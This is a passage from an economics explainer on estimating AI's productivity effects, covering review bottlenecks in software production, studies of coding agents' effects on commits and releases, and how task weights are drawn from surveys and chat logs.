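With fixed proportions, the developer's coding falls from 30 hours in every 100 to 13, and the other work grows from 70 to 87, although AI affected only coding. With an elasticity of 2, coding would grow to more than half of the working time. In METR's earlier example, the elasticity is 1, so the programmer still spent half the day on code after it became twice as fast. The time savings in that example, 25 per cent on the old tasks and 33 per cent on the new ones, imply that output rose by a factor of 1.33 or 1.5 respectively. Hulten's theorem gives 1.41.

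All of this assumes people can move to the other work. If developers only write code and a separate team of reviewers is fully occupied, faster coding lengthens the queue of unreviewed code. Output won't rise until the firm trains, moves or hires people to review code.

AI can also add to the other work. Suppose that the developer spends 20 of the 70 other hours reviewing code, and that AI-written code takes 25 per cent longer to review. The total becomes 10.7 + 25 + 50 = 85.7 hours, and the gain in output falls from 24 to 17 per cent. If reviewing took almost twice as long, the gain would disappear.

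People spend some of the freed time on work they would not otherwise have done. METR cites an internal Anthropic survey in which staff estimated that such work made up 27 per cent of what they did with Claude. This work is probably worth less than the average task, since nobody thought it worth doing before. TechInformed's *OpenAI finds users venturing beyond their job roles with ChatGPT* reports an analysis of more than 800,000 work-related messages, of which almost 17 per cent concerned tasks associated with another occupation. People may be using AI to take on new kinds of work, but chatbot messages don't record what the same people did before they had a chatbot.

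### Bottlenecks in software production

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks because the stages between writing code and publishing a program leave records. Developers save their work in small bundles called *commits*, ask colleagues to review and accept a set of changes in a *pull request*, and then publish a *release*.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied about 300 million work events recorded at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The firms adopted AI at different times, so Chen and Stratton could use a *staggered difference-in-differences* design, comparing the change at each firm after it adopted AI with the change over the same period at firms that adopted it later or not at all.

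After firms adopted AI agents, which can carry out long coding tasks with little supervision, lines of code rose by 30 per cent, commits by 20 per cent and pull requests by 23 per cent. Reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. The number of tasks and projects that firms completed did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12 per cent. Chen and Stratton found no sign that the tasks had become bigger. Firms did not use the gain to cut many jobs either, since the estimates rule out a fall in total employment of more than 2.9 per cent.

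Chen and Stratton attribute the missing output to the review bottleneck. The review records are direct evidence that reviewing got harder, but the output figures add little support for this explanation. If coding takes 30 per cent of the time and becomes 1.3 times as fast, the fixed-proportions formula predicts a 7 per cent rise in output and Hulten's theorem predicts 8 per cent, and the data are consistent with both.

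The design is sound only if early and late adopters would have followed similar paths without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depended largely on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots took, which probably had little to do with a firm's growth. That is plausible, but a firm that reorganised its engineering team when it bought the agents would still distort the comparison. The estimates also average heavy users of the tools with developers who ignored them.

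Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed individuals instead. They tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and estimated the effects of three generations of tools: software that completes lines as a developer types, agents that a developer supervises, and agents that work alone. The gains shrink at each step towards a finished product:

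| Weekly activity per developer | Combined effect of all three generations |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The 180 per cent rise in commits is a sum of effects on different groups of people: 36 per cent for those who adopted line completion in 2022, 109 per cent for supervised agents in 2025, and 34 per cent for agents working alone. It also averages each developer's percentage rise, and the least active developers had by far the largest rises. Weighting each quarter of the developers by its earlier commits reduces the figure to a little over 100 per cent. The 30 per cent rise in releases leaves out agents working alone, whose effect on releases Demirer and colleagues could not isolate. The rise in releases also varied widely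 by tool, from 29 per cent among people who adopted Claude Code to about 1 per cent with GitHub's supervised agent and none with OpenAI's Codex.

Adoption of these tools was not randomised, and developers tend to try new ones when they are about to be busy. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a similarly active developer who never visibly adopted one, using that developer's activity from exactly a year earlier. Using the earlier year avoids comparing adopters with people who were using AI privately, but it also means that any other change affecting developers over that year is counted as an effect of AI. Before adoption, the two groups' activity moved in parallel. With the same method, they found no lasting effect from a paid GitHub subscription without AI features, and a 23 per cent rise in commits after developers adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software. They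 treat 23 per cent as the most that the timing of adoption could explain. On that assumption, AI accounts for most of the rise in commits, but a 10 or 20 per cent rise in releases is much harder to separate from such biases.

They then fitted a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The best fit to the line-completion results had an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, close to fixed proportions. The model holds human effort at the later stages constant, so none of the time saved on coding goes into reviewing. In this model, the 228 per cent rise in lines of code from line completion raises releases by about 9 per cent, and an unlimited supply of code would add hardly any more. The researchers call the model highly stylised, and it has only two parameters, fitted to five numbers. Supervised agents raised releases by 20 per cent, probably because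 they also help with later stages.

User response is a stricter test than the number of releases, which is weak evidence of quality. Demirer and colleagues found that new apps on Apple's App Store rose from at most 50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but total ratings for new apps in their first three months did not rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from 79 to 86 per cent. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have the time to find them. This part of the study has no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the new apps exist because of AI.

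### Where the weights come from

Both formulas require data on how people divide their time or how firms divide their costs. *Time diaries*, in which workers write down what they are doing through the day, measure hours directly. But they take effort to keep, their categories are usually broad, and a diary kept now describes days that AI has already changed.

Lists of occupational tasks are easier to get. O*NET, an American government database, lists the tasks in each occupation and rates their importance, but it doesn't record how long they take. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, used it in four surveys of about 5,000 American adults each between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed workers the ten most important tasks for their occupation, then asked which ones they did and which ones they used AI for. In their framework,

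rise in output = sum over tasks of (share of work × share of workers using AI × gain for those workers).

If a task makes up 10 per cent of work, 40 per cent of the people who do it use AI, and AI raises their output on it by half, total output rises by 2 per cent. No task in the survey had more than 70 per cent of its workers using AI, so estimates that assume everyone uses it are far too high for now. Bick and colleagues acknowledge that their task shares are based on the number of people who do a task, not the hours they spend on it. Their formula also adds up the output of separate tasks, so it does not account for bottlenecks.

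Chat logs are a third source, and AI companies hold millions of them. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot into O*NET activities. But a task's share of chats is a poor measure of its share of work, because it also depends on how many people use AI for the task and how many chats each use takes.

Classifying AI use by task is also unreliable. Bick and colleagues found that OpenAI's classification put 15.1 per cent of ChatGPT use under "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4 per cent of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task. A lawyer who edits a contract is drafting legal documents in O*NET's terms, but the classifier usually has no information about the user's occupation. Work from many occupations therefore ends up under generic labels. The ten largest tasks account for 46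 to 61 per cent of use in the logs from three companies, compared with 22 per cent in the survey. Researchers who convert these logs into occupations will count lawyers' use of AI as editors' use.

The survey has the opposite weakness. Workers could choose only from the tasks listed for their occupation, so editing makes up only 0.1 per cent of the AI use they reported. The logs are probably the better record of what people ask AI to do, and the survey is probably the better record of which jobs they use it in, but neither measures hours.

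Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), which contains the Tamkin and McCrory estimate mentioned earlier, combines logs with task lists. Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimated how long each task took with AI and how long it would have taken a professional without AI, which averaged about 90 minutes. The 80 per cent saving comes from these estimates. Anthropic then used Hulten's theorem to calculate that current models could add 1.8 per cent a year to American labour productivity over ten years, if everyone adopted them within that time.

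The estimated savings are probably too large. Anthropic acknowledges that the logs miss time spent outside the chat, including checking and correcting Claude's work. In a test on 1,000 software tasks with recorded times, Claude ranked the tasks by length almost as well as developers had (a correlation of 0.44, against 0.50), but it overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. METR tried a similar method on 5,305 coding sessions by seven of its own staff and got speed-ups of between 1.5 and 13 times, which it regards as a loose upper limit. Its AI judge's time estimates were usually longer than people's, and they were for a typical experienced engineer, whereas people mostly do tasks they are unusually quick at.

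The time shares are guesses too. Claude estimated, for instance, that programmers spend 23 per cent of their time writing and maintaining code and 15 per cent analysing and rewriting programs. With savings this large, the choice of formula matters as much as the weights. An 80 per cent time saving makes a task five times as fast. If AI sped up only those two tasks by that much, programmers' output would rise by 84 per cent under Hulten's theorem and by 44 per cent under the fixed-proportions formula. Anthropic warns that the tasks AI speeds up least could become bottlenecks, but its 1.8 per cent estimate does not account for them.
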